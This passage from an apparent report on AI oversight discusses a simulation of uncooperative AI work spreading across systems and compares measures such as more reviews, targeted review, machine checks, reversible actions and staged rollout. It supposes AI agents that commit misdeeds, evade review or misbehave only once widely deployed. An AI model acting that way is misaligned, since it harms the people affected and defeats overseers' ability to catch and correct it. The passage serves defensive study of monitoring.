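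EleutherAI also ran the model with many different inputs, and 35% of the runs stayed below 10% in the long run. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour equalled human labour, the chance of a good outcome rose to 60%. If it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. When AI labour reached five times human labour, the corresponding chances were 79% and 22%. But every good run had a bad counterpart, and observed misbehaviour in the two runs stayed within two percentage points indefinitely. As with a shared flaw, people often get a warning, but its absence doesn't prove that they are safe.

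EleutherAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. It treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, which isn't true now. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The model holds leakage constant, although it could rise as AI systems take on more ambitious goals. It also assumes that corrections never hit cooperative work by mistake, so it can't estimate the harm from false alarms. EleutherAI considers the model less reliable when the uncooperative pool is large, as it is in the central result.

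Little direct evidence supports several of the most important inputs. For example, EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative work reproduces itself as well as cooperative work because it has no strong reason to choose another value. The 25% is a share of work rather than the probability of a particular harm, so it is not an estimate of p, and with inputs this uncertain it is not a forecast either. The model is more useful for explaining how growth can make monitoring worse, which the three simple cases leave out by keeping d at 0.2.

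### Restoring protection as deployment grows

The table below shows what several changes would do for an AI that makes a billion decisions a year.

| Change | Main term it changes | Chance of catching one decisive act | Shared flaw: average misdeeds up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 100,000 random reviews | – | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Ten times as many reviews | r | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| Half the reviews go to the riskiest decisions | Share of the loss that reviews cover | 4% | 100,000 |
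| Machine check of every decision, with a 90% chance of sharing the flaw | r and d | 8.9% | 50,000 if it shares the flaw, about 1 if not |
| People can reverse any action for 90 days | a | 0.002% | 50,000, but people can undo 39% of them |
| People review the first 100,000 decisions before wider use | r, by keeping N small at first | 20% if the act comes this early | 5 |

Adding reviewers raises r, at a cost of 60 cents a decision. This helps a great deal with shared flaws and very little with decisive acts. It also doesn't keep up with growth for long. Naito shows that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. If AI decisions grew tenfold each year, doubling the reviewers would delay it by less than four months. Slowing the growth of the load works better, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left. The model is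 uncalibrated, and Naito designed it for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agent can limit N directly.

Better targeting leaves r unchanged but directs reviews to the decisions where the most harm is expected. In the table, 50,000 reviews go to the riskiest decisions, which are assumed to carry a fifth of the expected loss. The other 50,000 reviews remain random, which leaves a 63% chance of exposing a shared flaw within a year. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, supports keeping some ordinary review. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 25 jurisdictions still met the study's target if people also reviewed unflagged cases, compared with 17 if they relied on the flags alone. Some kinds of error would have been missed even if the AI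 had flagged everything it was able to detect. The study covered errors in benefit payments rather than attempts to evade review, and evasion would make the random reviews more important.

Machine assistance can raise r by checking decisions that people never see, or raise d by showing reviewers what matters. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can process. If such a tool let the employee review a payment in three seconds instead of 30 with the same chance of noticing a theft, one person could review ten times as many payments. Keeping the same chance of noticing is hard, since some summaries of an agent's work have made people more confident without helping them reject more wrong answers.

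Slower or reversible actions raise a. If the flaw is shared, they also limit the harm from earlier misdeeds, because once someone catches one, the company can search its records for others and undo those that are still reversible. After any given misdeed, the average wait until the first catch is six months. If people can reverse an action for 30 days, they can undo about 15% of the misdeeds that came before the first catch. The share rises to 39% with 90 days and 86% with a year. These shares don't depend on N, so the number of misdeeds people can undo grows with the deployment. This works for payments that a bank can return, but not for stolen secrets.

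A slow start is the cheapest way to reduce harm before discovery. The chance of exposing a shared flaw depends on how many decisions people review, not on how many the agent makes. The company could therefore limit the agent to 100,000 decisions, have people review them all, and expand its use only if they find nothing. The review would take 21 people about a week and cost no more than the employee does in a year. It would have the same 86% chance of exposing a flawed agent, but after an average of five misdeeds instead of 50,000. An agent that misbehaves only after it is widely deployed would pass this trial, so the company would still need random reviews and reversible actions afterwards.
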